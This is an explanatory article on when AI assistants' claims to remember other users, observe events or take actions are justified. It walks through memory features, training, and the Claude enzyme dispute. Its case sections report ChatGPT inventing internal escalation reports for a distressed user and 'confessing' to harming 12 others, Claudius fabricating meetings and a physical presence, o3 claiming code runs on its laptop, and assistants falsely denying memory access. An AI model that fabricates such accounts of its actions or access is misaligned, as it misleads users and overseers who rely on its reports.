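# When AI Assistants Speak as Though They Remember Other Users

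## What an assistant can know about other conversations

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer requests in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a statistical system its developer trained on a very large body of text. Their answers sometimes include remarks that people would make from experience, such as "many people tell me this", "I've seen this go wrong" or "my users usually prefer the second option". Read literally, these remarks imply that the assistant remembers conversations with other people, knows its users as a group, or has watched events happen. Whether any of this is true depends on what information the assistant can access while it writes.

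In a hypothetical case, a nurse tells an assistant that she is thinking of resigning from a ward that has worn her out for two years. The assistant replies with sympathy, suggests that she look at her savings first, and adds, "Most people who tell me this end up glad they left."

For that last sentence to be true in the way she will probably take it, other people must have told this assistant something similar, and it must have a record of those conversations, or at least a count drawn from them. It must also know what happened to those people afterwards, which is the hardest requirement because someone who resigns has little reason to come back and say how it went. Suppose a thousand people told the assistant about such a plan, a hundred wrote again months later, and eighty of those were glad. The eighty are most of the people who wrote again, but nobody knows about the other nine hundred,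 who may well differ from those who came back. Assistants do not have perfect recall of every chat, and even one that did would struggle to justify what this one told the nurse.

### How a model produces a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it draws one token, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again until the reply is complete. In symbols, the model supplies

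P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

where xₜ is the next token, x₁ to xₜ₋₁ are all the tokens before it, and θ stands for the model's weights.

The weights are the numbers, usually many billions, that hold what the model has learned. During training, the developer runs the model over text, compares its predictions with the tokens that follow, and adjusts the weights to make those tokens a little more probable. The tokens before the one being predicted make up the context, which is all the text and data the model can read while it writes. It includes the user's messages, instructions from the developer or a business, notes fetched by other software, and search results.

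An ordinary chat runs the formula forward without changing the weights θ, so they are the same after the nurse closes the window as they were before she opened it. The provider stores a log of what she wrote in a database, but the model can't access that database unless somebody builds a connection.

Apart from random sampling, everything that shapes an assistant's reply is in either the model's weights or its context. Information about other users can enter the weights only through training, so it typically appears only in a later version of the model. It can enter the context within seconds, but only if software or a person puts it there.

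### What training can carry

Most of what a model learns about people comes from text that had nothing to do with the assistant, such as books, news, advice columns, and forum threads where people describe quitting a job and how it went. A model can learn from these that people who write about leaving exhausting jobs often describe relief, along with worries about money. An assistant can honestly share that as a generalisation about what people write, though none of those people were talking to the assistant.

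A provider can train its models on users' chats where its terms allow it. At OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, this depends on the type of account. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, as of late October 2026, the company may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models when the "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on. By default, it does not train on content from its Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces.

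If the nurse's chat does enter a training set, it will very slightly change the weights of a later version of the model. Training adjusts those weights to predict text, without recording who wrote what or how many people said the same thing. Models do sometimes reproduce rare or much-repeated passages word for word, so a particular exchange could in principle leak. Even then, the model could not reliably identify whether the passage came from a chat, a forum or a novel.

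Developers learn less from ratings. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes how ChatGPT users who request a copy of their data receive a list of the replies they have rated along with their chats. Developers can use such ratings to make well-liked kinds of reply more likely. But a thumbs-up records only that somebody liked a reply while reading it, not what happened afterward, such as whether she resigned or how she felt the following spring. Rating a reply may also change what the provider can do with the chat. *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (Research POP, 2026), a summary of a report by Tom Howarth in *Science*, passes on the advice to check a service's terms for exceptions tied to feedback or safety review.

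### The dispute over Claude's enzyme finding

A company's terms describe what it may do with chats, not whether particular chats were used to train the model. A dispute in autumn 2026 suggests how little an outsider can find out about that.

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that its model, Claude, had found a new enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system, which the company named ART, combines a known type of enzyme with a run of DNA repeats that resemble CRISPR, the bacterial mechanism used in much gene editing.

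Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that his group had been studying the same enzymes since 2022. The group had published none of this work, but it had regularly used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with Claude in the process. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), which draws on *New York Times* reporting, quotes Mestre's concern that "this information was used to train future versions of the models".

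Anthropic responded in a statement that it was "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system" and that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts". The company added that its molecular biology team has no access to such transcripts.

The sentence about training rules out, without qualification, the use of any user's transcripts, and so rules out the route through the weights. The remark about the biology team rules out a different route, in which people on the project read the chats and steered the search accordingly. The sentence about published work rules out neither route, because Mestre's complaint concerned unpublished work.

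Nobody has shown the denial to be wrong. In *AI开始“抢跑”，科研规则面临新考验*, 张 (2026) reported for China's *Science and Technology Daily* that Mestre cannot establish whether his group's material influenced the finding and has no evidence that Anthropic used it. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that he is giving up Claude anyway.

The finding's resemblance to his drafts is weak evidence that it came from them, because there were other ways to arrive at it. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier studies had identified the underlying enzyme, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the *Times* that "Many of us know about these systems." Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Resolution, says in 张's article that models will keep reaching answers before scientists do, even without access to private data, because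 accumulated public knowledge is enough to work from. An outsider would need the list of texts used in training and the logs of who opened which transcripts to tell these explanations apart, and the company holds both.

Mestre's group privately called the enzymes "jumbotrons". Before newspapers printed the nickname, somebody could have run a partial test by checking whether Claude connected it with the right biology. A correct connection would have been strong evidence, but a failure would have proved little, since models absorb much more than they can recite. Asking Claude about its training would not help, because its answer would come from the same weights and context as any other answer, and the weights contain no list of sources.

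In a similar case, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster asked whether work that he and Levent Alpöge had done with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, could have contributed to a major mathematical result that OpenAI's agents produced in September. OpenAI replied that its investigation had confirmed the recent Codex activity could not have influenced the model or the result. Again, the company had examined its own records. Its finding is evidence, since only the company can examine those records, but nobody else can repeat the check.

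According to Research POP's summary, Howarth's report adds that a bar on training does not necessarily bar every other kind of processing. Someone who analysed many conversations together might see which problems were attracting attention in a small field, or where researchers were stuck. Howarth raises this as a possibility and does not suggest that it happened in either dispute. Such an analysis would inform the company's staff, and the findings would reach the model only if staff then put them into a training set or a context.

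All of this concerns the route that information might take. None of these accounts has Claude telling anyone that it remembered the Copenhagen chats.

### Memory of one user

Information can reach a reply much faster through per-user memory. This product feature stores notes or past chats of one user and places them in the context of that user's later chats, without changing the model's weights. Dash and colleagues list ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude among the assistants that now have this feature, which ChatGPT introduced first.

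According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. The software looks for relevant material when that seems likely to improve the answer, rather than searching the whole history for every reply. A list of sources may appear under a reply, but it may omit some of what shaped the wording. Users can turn memory off. A temporary chat does not create or update memories, but it can read existing ones if the user chooses that option at the start.

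If the nurse comes back in March with memory on, the assistant may well be able to write "In November you told me you were thinking of resigning", and be right. It learns nothing that way about other nurses. (A connected mailbox does contain letters from other people, so one user's memory can hold her friends' words. They still come from her account.)

Dash and colleagues studied what the stored notes look like in practice. They recruited 80 ChatGPT users, mostly in the United States and Europe, who exercised their legal right to a copy of their data and donated it. The researchers searched the files for the traces that ChatGPT's memory tool leaves when it saves something. They found 2,050 memory entries, from 65 of the 80 people, in conversations containing 22,971 user messages. Roughly one message in eleven had triggered an entry.

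Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed an explicit request to remember or forget something. The system created the other 96% automatically. The researchers identified requests by searching for words like "remember", "store" and "save", so they would have missed unusually worded requests, but the true figure is unlikely to be far off. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a study of 7,051 ChatGPT memory updates, found almost the same split, with 95.36% made automatically and 4.64% at the user's request.

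The other headline figure, which Dash and colleagues report, is that 84% of the memories are directly grounded in what they call user context. This figure needs more care because it measures overlap in wording. It is the average share of an entry's tokens that also occur somewhere in the user's full history. That history includes earlier memory entries written by the system itself, and any long history contains many common words. The overlap is 63% with the user's own messages in the same conversation, and 47% with the single message that triggered the entry.

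For a more informative measure, they had a judge model (a language model that scores another model's output) rate how well the user's history supported each entry.

| Judge model's rating | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Directly stated, or a paraphrase or summary | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported | 4% |

Two of the researchers rated a sample of 50 entries by hand and agreed with the judge model about 94% of the time. Some entries scored low because the user had uploaded a file that the judge model could not see. Others scored low because they went slightly beyond what the user had said. For example, one person asked for bands like Nirvana, and the system stored the note "User likes Nirvana."

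The study examined stored notes but not what ChatGPT later said based on them. Its findings are still relevant to a sentence like "you told me you like Nirvana". Even when memory works as designed, that sentence may be based on a note that software wrote about the user, and the note can include more than the user said.

### Other people's information in the context

Some systems let several people, or several copies of a model, write to a shared store of notes. The software then adds one person's notes to the context of a colleague's chat. ChatGPT's project-only memory is narrower. Within one account, it lets chats refer to other conversations in the same project but to nothing outside it. Agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks, can share notes in the same way. Anthropic's enzyme search used 949 agent sessions and produced written reports for human reviewers. A further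 session given all those reports could write "most of the other sessions found nothing unusual" if that were true, and anyone with the reports could check.

Businesses that build on a model usually write instructions that the model reads before the user's first message, and these can include customer data. For example, the nurse's hospital might run an assistant for its staff and include the results of a leavers' survey in the instructions. If 140 of the 212 nurses who resigned and answered the survey were glad six months later that they had left, the assistant could give her those figures. This channel comes closest to supporting the original sentence because it includes both a count and an outcome. However, the nurses gave their answers to the hospital, and the assistant knows the numbers only from the hospital's report.

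A web search can give an assistant published research on how people use assistants. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million scientific messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists, and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. With that study in its context, ChatGPT could report the finding and name the source. Without the study in its context or some trace of it in its weights, the model that answered those scientists would have no knowledge of the pattern. OpenAI holds the logs and can count them, and it is easy to mistake what OpenAI knows about its users for what ChatGPT knows about them.

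The table lists what an assistant could honestly say based on each channel, mostly for the nurse's case. Nothing in it would justify saying "most people who tell me this end up glad they left".

| Channel | What it can carry | A sentence it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Training text in general | Patterns in what people have written | "People who write about leaving jobs like yours often describe relief." |
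| User chats used for training | Faint traces in a later version's weights, without a count or a reliable record of who said what | The same kind of sentence; also "My training included chats with users", if the developer has confirmed it |
| User ratings | Which replies readers liked at the time | "My developer used people's ratings in training me", if the developer has confirmed it; nothing about how their lives went |
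| Per-user memory | Notes and past chats of one person, some of them inferred | "In November you told me you were thinking of resigning." |
| Memory shared by a team or between agents | Notes from other people or agents in the same group | "A colleague's note from Tuesday lists two vacancies on the day ward." |
| Instructions from a business | Whatever customer or staff data the business includes | "In the hospital's survey, 140 of the 212 leavers who answered were glad six months later." |
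| Search results and published usage studies | Findings with a source that the user can check | "In a study of 1,819 scientists, reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages to ChatGPT." |

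## Three kinds of claim, and the opposite error

"Most people who tell me this end up glad they left" is a self-location claim. A self-location claim is any statement, explicit or implied, about which conversations, people, places, times or actions the speaker has access to. The nurse's assistant could have made such a claim in several ways, and each would be true under different conditions.

If the assistant had written, "A nurse on another ward told me the same thing last week," that would have been a claim of cross-conversation memory, because the assistant would be presenting itself as recalling a particular exchange outside the present one. The sentence it did write is a claim of aggregate user experience, because it implies that the assistant has learned from dealing with its users what they generally say, do or are like. "I've watched people burn out on wards like yours" would be a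 claim of personal observation, in which the assistant says it saw, did, tried or lived through something itself. "People who write about leaving jobs like yours often describe relief" is a training-derived generalisation, which rests on patterns learned from training data. It is not a self-location claim, because the assistant doesn't claim to have met the cases.

A self-location claim can be true only if the event happened, but the assistant is justified in making it only if a record of the event has also reached it, nearly always through its context. A nurse somewhere probably did confide in the same assistant last week, so the sentence about another ward might happen to be true, but the assistant would still have made it up.

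| Kind of claim | What must have happened | What the assistant needs in its context |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-conversation memory | The particular exchange took place, much as the assistant describes it | The past chat, or an accurate note of it |
| Aggregate user experience | Somebody counted or surveyed the users in question, including any outcome the claim mentions | The result, and the fact that it concerns the assistant's own users |
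| Personal observation | The assistant took the action, or received the image, file or reading | The log of the action, or the material itself |

### Rankings among users

Claims of aggregate user experience are easy to spot when users ask how they compare with other users. In an undated forum post, *ChatGPT says I am rare and nonlinear*, a user reports that ChatGPT described them as a rare type whose way of asking questions could help develop better human-AI interaction. When the user asked for a percentage, ChatGPT said that such users might be "just a few hundred among millions". The user was already thinking of turning the chats into a portfolio, and asked the forum whether ChatGPT's description was a real insight or "AI sugarcoating".

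Diane Anne got a more detailed answer, which she described in *What my AI use reveals about me*, an undated post to an online community for people learning to use AI. ChatGPT told her that she averaged about 7.5 messages per thread while most people stop at one to three, and that this put her in the top 5 to 10 percent. It also placed her in the top 1 to 2 percent for combining several fields, such as health, law and programming. She sensibly asked how it could compare her with the many people who opt out of having their chats used for training. ChatGPT replied that training data was different from "usage metadata", which it said was available from everyone, and she accepted this.

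The distinction is real, but OpenAI holds any such metadata, and nothing in her post suggests that ChatGPT had it in context. The figure of 7.5 messages could be genuine, because it describes her own chats and a memory feature might include it. To rank her, ChatGPT would also have needed the same figure for other users. To put her in the top 1 to 2 percent for combining fields, someone would have had to score other people's chats on that quality.

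These two posts are anecdotes from people who chose to share them, so they don't show how often this happens. Neither includes the full chat or what else was in the context, so they don't prove that ChatGPT invented the rankings. But invention is by far the most likely explanation, because an ordinary chat contains no comparison data.

ChatGPT does sometimes give users a ranking based on a count. OpenAI released an end-of-year recap in December 2025, and in Android Authority's *Not going to lie, ChatGPT's new year end recap made me feel* (2025), a heavy user describes learning from it that they were in the top 1% for messages sent. According to OpenAI's help page *Your Year with ChatGPT*, the recap is open only to people who have turned on both saved memories and chat history and have used the product enough, and it leaves out temporary chats. The page does not give OpenAI's method for calculating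 the ranking, but a company that stores the messages can count them and rank its users by the total.

The recap stays in the user's history as a conversation, and users can ask further questions in it. If the Android Authority writer had asked there, "How do I compare with other people?", ChatGPT could have answered "You're in the top 1% for messages sent" and been right, because the figure was in its context. The same words in a fresh chat, with no such figure available, would be an invention. A reader can't tell the two apart from the wording, although the quantity offers a clue: software can count messages, whereas nobody has defined how "nonlinear" a user is. (The recap also gave the writer an award for "Most Likely to Turn a Phone Plan into a Philosophy", which has the grammar of a ranking but is plainly a joke.)

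### Promises to remember, and reports to staff

An assistant that says "I'll keep track of this for you" is claiming that it will remember the issue in later conversations. Whether it will depends largely on whether per-user memory is on. In *Clarification needed on memory and tracking promises in ChatGPT*, an undated post on OpenAI's forum, sai complained that the assistant often offered to "track" or "remember" an issue, then lost all of it in a new chat. The post doesn't mention which settings were on.

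A related promise is that someone at the company will look at the conversation. The best-documented case involves Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner. Over about three weeks in May 2025, ChatGPT persuaded him that he had discovered a revolutionary form of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting payments and communications. He stopped believing this after Google's Gemini told him that the chance of it being true was close to zero. He then asked ChatGPT to report the episode to OpenAI so that the company could protect other users.

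Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the whole exchange of more than a million words. The blog post *Chatbot Psychosis* (2025) quotes his analysis at length. ChatGPT first told Brooks that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". When he doubted this, it said that his distressed language had automatically triggered a moderation flag and that it had also triggered one manually. A few hours later he asked for the status of the report, and ChatGPT replied that it had submitted multiple critical flags and that the conversation was now "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

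ChatGPT had no means of doing this. By the definitions above, "I have escalated this" is a claim of personal observation because it reports the assistant's own action. A log of that action would support the claim, but there was no action to log. ChatGPT also had no basis for claiming that the chat had been automatically flagged. OpenAI's software might have flagged it, but the model would have had that information only if someone had put the result in its context.

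Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly*, reported for *Fortune* that the claims were persuasive enough to make Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, wonder whether the company had added the ability since he left. He asked, and OpenAI confirmed that it had not. A spokesperson told Nolan that the chats involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved its replies to people in distress. The spokesperson listed referrals to professional help, stronger safeguards and reminders to take breaks, none of which deals with invented reports.

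Brooks eventually wrote to OpenAI's support team himself. After some automated messages, the first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and the memories it had stored. He objected that this was "a serious report of psychological harm" and received a generic message about hallucination. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed for Brooks in his lawsuit against OpenAI, alleges that a support agent later acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards". The complaint gives only one side, but it quotes the same messages about the false reports as Adler does.

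It is hard to say how much damage the false reports did by themselves. Brooks told Michigan Public (2026) that the experience was the most traumatic of his life and that he had suicidal thoughts. But he was describing the whole episode, and the delusion had done most of its harm before he asked for a report. The false reports gave him a reason to wait for help that wasn't coming. Adler mentions another distressed user, who believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives. That man died in a confrontation with police in April 2025, and the extracts don't establish what part the belief played.

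In another case, ChatGPT made a direct claim about conversations with other people. A *New York Times* article, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, describes how Eugene Torres came to suspect that ChatGPT was lying to him and confronted it. ChatGPT said that it had manipulated him, that it had wanted to break him, and that it had done the same to 12 other people, of whom "none fully survived the loop". This combines all three kinds of claim, because ChatGPT said that it recalled other exchanges, counted users with a particular outcome, and described something it had done to them. It would need support on every row of the table, but nothing suggests that the model had access to anyone else's chats. Torres believed it, and ChatGPT then gave him a plan to expose the deception by alerting OpenAI and the press.

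After Brooks and Torres each caught ChatGPT in a falsehood, it made new false statements about what it had done while apologising to Brooks and confessing to Torres. An assistant's admission of dishonesty is therefore no reason to believe the details that come with it.

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) looked for a wider version of this behaviour in 391,562 messages collected from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They defined 28 labels and had a judge model apply them. One label covers messages in which the chatbot misrepresents its abilities, for example by implying access, actions or commitments it cannot plausibly have. Brooks's "flags" and Torres's 12 victims would fit that description, but so would many statements unrelated to self-location, such as an offer to do work beyond the model's skill.

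Every participant received at least one message that misrepresented the chatbot's abilities or its sentience. The chatbot was about 1.3 times as likely as usual to misrepresent its abilities within the three messages after a user treated it as a person. The judge model's labels matched the majority view of human raters 77.9% of the time on a sample of 560 messages. The researchers recruited people whom chatbots had harmed, and most of the chats were with a single model, GPT-4o, so the figures can't be used to estimate how common such messages are among users in general. They do show that the behaviour goes beyond a few cases picked out by journalists.

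### Things the assistant says it did

Claims of personal observation can be true when a model has tools. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an experiment in which a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. It could search the web, write emails, keep notes, message customers on Slack and change prices. When demand for Sumo Citrus rose, it raised the price from $2.50 to $2.95. "I raised the price of the Sumo Citrus" would have been an accurate report of its own action, verifiable in the checkout system.

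On 31 March 2025 Claudius said it had discussed restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, which was helping to run the experiment. No such person worked there, so this was a false claim of cross-conversation memory. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. During the same exchanges it wrote that it had signed the contract "in person" at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

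Staff replied that a language model cannot wear clothes or carry a parcel. Claudius then tried to send a series of emails to Anthropic's security team. It later wrote in its notes that it had met the security team, who had told it that somebody had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. No meeting had taken place. Claudius gave staff this explanation and went back to running the shop. Anthropic does not know why the episode began or ended.

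Claudius kept notes to consult later, including an entry about the invented meeting. If it had read that entry a week afterwards and written "Security told me in April that it was a joke", it would have been reporting its records faithfully, but the statement would still have been false. Testing a claim therefore means checking whether something in the context supports it and whether that record is accurate.

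This has also happened outside Anthropic's shop. *My system denied having memories even though they were*, a post from August 2026, describes a model connected to a memory database that its user had built. One morning a logging program wrongly wrote in the system's records that the system had refused something. The system mistook the entry for its own memory and added details, until the user corrected the record that afternoon.

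In two older incidents, no record supported the assistant's claim. In 2024, Meta's assistant wrote in a Facebook group that it had a child. In 2025, Transluce, a research organisation that tests AI models, found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 described running code on its own laptop. The laptop claim is more dangerous because many assistants can run code, and only the log could show whether this one had, whereas most readers know that software has no children.

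Some claims of personal observation are vaguer. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot replies to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas, a rater flagged a reply in which GPT-4o wrote "I think about it all the time." The rater recorded this as a reference to consciousness. It also implies that the model goes on thinking between messages, but a chat model computes only while it is producing a reply. Another rater found that GPT-5 seemed to understand its position as a machine. These are single comments on two models that newer ones have since replaced, and the raters were looking for signs of claimed sentience, so the comments are evidence about a related behaviour.

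### False denial of access

An assistant can also make the opposite error, a false denial of access, by saying it cannot see or remember something it can. In an early example from 2023, Snapchat's assistant, My AI, told users it did not know their location and then recommended places near them.

Assistants with per-user memory can make the same mistake about a person's past. In *Developer Discovers Google Gemini Accessing Personal Context Data*, JakaJancar describes asking Gemini a basic programming question and getting an answer that mentioned he had used a tool called Alembic. When he asked about this, Gemini denied having access to personal information, but the reasoning displayed under "Show thinking" referred to his history with the tool. The first reply had already stated the detail as something Gemini knew about him, so the evidence doesn't depend only on the displayed reasoning, which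 is an imperfect guide to how a model reached its answer.

Some commenters took the displayed reasoning to show that Gemini had instructions not to mention the stored profile. A product team could have a decent motive for that, because few people want every suggestion about dog food to begin by citing their profile. But not mentioning a source is different from denying that it exists when the user asks.

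The August 2026 post gives a much fuller account, because its writer stores everything the model receives on each call. On the evening of 22 August, she told her system that she had completed a technical AI safety course and that she wasn't sure whether it knew. It replied, in Italian, that it hadn't known, that it had no memory of conversations before this session, and that it was learning everything she told it now for the first time. Yet the context for that reply included her own sentence from six days earlier saying that she had finished the course. The sentence was in a block labelled as past conversation turns, and it had also been in the context for two other calls in the previous 15 minutes.

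The reply contains two claims, and only one is clearly false. "I have no memory of previous conversations" can be read as true, because the model by itself keeps nothing between calls. The claim to be learning about the course for the first time is false, because the model had already been given the information. About twenty hours later, on a scheduled run, the same system mentioned its retrieved memories unprompted and said that it and the user had discussed the matter before, so it was able to recognise the block as a record of earlier conversations.

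The writer offers four explanations. The model may have failed to use material at the end of a long context. It may have read the block but not counted that as remembering. It may have produced a stock reply to her "I don't know if you knew." Or it may have had some reason to withhold the information, which she considers the least supported explanation. To separate the first two, she proposes moving the block to see whether the denials change, then renaming it and checking again. She has not yet found a design that cleanly varies both position and name.

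She also searched 88 stored calls in which the memory block had something in it, and found two apparent denials, one of them a false alarm. One real case in 88 is about 1.1%, but with so few calls the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03% to 6%, even if the search missed nothing. The post compares this with work by Yuan, Su and Yao, who tested nine memory set-ups on 1,540 questions and found that answers contradicted the retrieved memories in 0.4% to 1.4% of cases. Those were errors about what a memory contained, such as giving April for March. The writer looked for a measurement of how often assistants deny having memories at all, and found none.

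### Why a rule against overclaiming would make denials worse

After reading about Brooks and Torres, a developer might want to tell its model never to claim knowledge of another conversation, and leave it there. The trouble is that a model often has to judge whether something in its context counts as access. Suppose that, on the evidence in front of it, the chance that it really does have a record of an earlier chat is p. Let a be the penalty for a false claim of access and b the penalty for a false denial. Claiming access then carries an expected penalty of (1 − p)a, and denying it carries pb. Claiming is the better choice only if

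p > a / (a + b)

If the two errors are equally bad, the model should claim access whenever it is more likely than not to have it. If a false claim is three times as bad as a false denial, the model should claim access only when its probability of having access is above 75%. A rule that punishes only overclaiming sets b to zero, which raises the threshold to 1. The model then does best to deny access unless it is certain, and even when it is certain, the rule doesn't penalize denial.

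In March the nurse asks, "Do you remember what I told you about my job?" A note from November is in the context, and the model is 95% confident that it is a genuine record of her chat. Under the one-sided rule, the model should still answer that it has no memory of earlier conversations. She would then have no reason to check the stored note for errors, or to delete it if she doesn't want the assistant to have it.

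Any fixed sentence about memory has the same problem. In the forum post about broken promises, sai suggested that OpenAI should tell users plainly that ChatGPT does not retain memory between sessions. That warning would be accurate for a chat with memory switched off, but a false denial for the millions of people who have it on.

A blanket denial would not have served Brooks well either. The statement "Nobody at OpenAI will see this conversation" would have been as baseless as ChatGPT's invented flags. Moore and colleagues note that in August 2025, three months after his ordeal, OpenAI described sending chats to human reviewers when a user indicates a risk of physical harm. A user who believed the denial might disclose something in the false belief that the chat was private. The accurate answer was that ChatGPT could not file a report itself and had no information about whether OpenAI's own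 systems had flagged the chat, but that Brooks could write to the support team.

A developer that tested only for overclaiming would probably not notice any of this. Its count of false claims of memory would not change when the assistant replaced a true "you told me in November" with "I have no memory of that", and would fall when the assistant stopped inventing a memory.

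## When such a statement is misleading

The nurse's assistant gave her sensible advice when it suggested that she look at her savings, and she may well end up glad that she left. Someone could reasonably ask what is wrong with adding "Most people who tell me this end up glad they left", if it comforts her and points her towards a decent decision. The case against the sentence goes like this:

1. The sentence conveys that the assistant has heard from people in her position and knows how things turned out for them.
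2. An ordinary listener takes it that way.
3. The assistant has no such source.
4. The source affects how much she should believe the sentence.

The sentence therefore misleads her, even if the advice is sound and most people who leave such jobs are glad they did.

The third premise holds in any ordinary chat, where the assistant has no record of other users. The rest of the argument depends on how people understand language, what they believe about chatbots, and how evidence should change a person's mind.

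### How a sentence conveys its source

The words "who tell me this" explicitly refer only to people telling the assistant something. The nurse will infer much more, and the philosopher Paul Grice explained how in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He assumed that people in a conversation cooperate by giving about as much information as its purpose requires, keeping to the point, trying to be clear, and not saying things for which they lack adequate evidence. A listener who assumes this can work out things the speaker never said. In Grice's best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a pupil who wants a job in philosophy. The letter praises only the pupil's English and his attendance at tutorials. The reader concludes that the pupil is no good at philosophy, because a teacher with anything better to report would have reported it. Grice called what a speaker conveys in this way, beyond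 the literal meaning of the words, an implicature.

The nurse can reason in the same way. The assistant mentioned other people in reply to her worry, which would be pointless unless their situations resembled hers. It said "most", so she infers that it knows what happened to a fair number of them, because a cooperative speaker who knew of only two or three would have told her so. She ends up believing that the assistant knows the outcomes for a fair number of comparable people, although it never explicitly said this.

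A speaker can usually cancel an implicature. "Jo ate some of the cake" suggests that Jo left some, but as *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?* (2020) points out, the speaker can add that Jo in fact ate all of it. Trying to cancel a claim about the source shows whether a sentence only suggests that claim or commits the speaker to it. "Nurses often feel relieved after they resign, though I've never dealt with one" is a little awkward but consistent, while "Most people who tell me this end up glad, though nobody has ever told me this" contradicts itself. An assistant could repair the first kind of sentence by adding a clause about where the information comes from, but would have to rewrite the second.

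Sometimes the statement misleads through a presupposition. *Pregnant Questions* (2023), a study of how to answer questions about maternal health, describes a presupposition as an implicit assumption that people in a conversation take for granted. "When I last helped a nurse with this, she waited for her bonus" presupposes that the assistant has helped a nurse before. Because the sentence is about the bonus, the listener would have to interrupt to question whether there was ever another nurse.

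In *Evidentiality* (2004), the linguist Alexandra Aikhenvald estimates that about a quarter of the world's languages require speakers to use grammatical markers, called evidentials, to show how they know what they are saying. Tariana, a language of north-west Amazonia, has five. Somebody who reports that José played football must choose a form that shows whether they saw the game, heard it, inferred it from his missing boots, assumed it because he always plays on Sundays, or were told about it. A speaker who learned of the game from a neighbour but uses the form for having seen it misstates how they know, even if José did play.

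In English, speakers can choose whether to indicate how they know something, using phrases such as "apparently", "I gather" and "I've seen". When an assistant writes "I've seen this go wrong", it uses the English counterpart of the eyewitness form for something it could at best report or infer.

Even English has words that imply first-hand experience without any such phrase. If a friend tells you that the soup is delicious, you assume she has tasted it. Philosophers and linguists call this the acquaintance inference. "The soup isn't delicious" also implies that she has tasted it, but "The soup must be delicious" doesn't. The implication is also hard to cancel, since "The soup is delicious, but I haven't tried it" sounds wrong in a way that the correction about Jo's cake does not. In *Taste Predicates and the Acquaintance Inference* (2014), Dilip Ninan discusses this pattern and suggests,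 roughly, that people should assert only what they know, and that someone can normally know how a thing tastes only by tasting it.

An assistant that recommends a restaurant's "delicious" soup hints at personal observation, even without using the word "I". So does one that says "Leaving a job like that is such a relief". "Reviewers call the soup delicious" and "That sounds exhausting" avoid the problem because they show where the judgement comes from.

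### What people believe about chatbot memory

A competent listener would infer all this from a human adviser. But the nurse knows she is typing to a machine, so whether she draws the same conclusion depends on what she thinks the machine can remember.

The closest evidence comes from *LLM-powered socially assistive robot-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy exercises* (Kian, Zong and colleagues, 2026), in which 38 university students did therapy exercises at home over 15 days using a worksheet, a chatbot or a small robot. The chatbot and the robot both ran on GPT-3.5, and the chatbot kept nothing between sessions. Both occasionally replied as though they remembered earlier sessions or were planning later ones, with remarks like "Let's talk about this next time". Interviews afterwards showed that these replies had led some students to believe the systems could remember past conversations.

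So people can believe such remarks even after days of using the system. However, the study doesn't include a count of those who did, and the students were mistaken about the system's memory of their own sessions. To believe the sentence about resigning, the nurse would have to think that the system can draw on other people's conversations in hers.

Some people do believe something like that. *Using large language models to support pre-service teachers mathematical reasoning* reports on 129 student teachers at the University of Siegen in Germany who answered an open question in December 2023 about how ChatGPT works. Nineteen of them wrote that it learns through its conversations, and one thought it might pick up knowledge by talking to "other people". The true number is probably higher, because the researchers counted an answer only when two coders agreed on it, and a student might hold the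 belief without mentioning it. Another 18 wrote that they didn't understand how ChatGPT works, or didn't understand part of it.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 chatbot users in China and found a similar range of beliefs. Some thought a chatbot's memory ended with the chat window. Others thought their chats went into the model's training data, and one of them worried about what would happen to the information. A few described software that picks out important points and stores them separately, which is close to how per-user memory works. Many admitted they had no clear idea, and one participant who did AI research had never used the feature. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), middle schoolers tried to spot an AI agent among human players. One pupil asked whether the agent carried what it had learned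 from one game into the next, and another was surprised to find that it remembered the day before.

A different misunderstanding may matter more. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) reports that 45% of survey respondents thought an AI system answers a question by looking up the exact answer in a database. Only 28% correctly chose the option that it guesses the next words from learned patterns. Someone who believes in the database could easily conclude that it includes other users and what happened to them, though the survey didn't ask about this.

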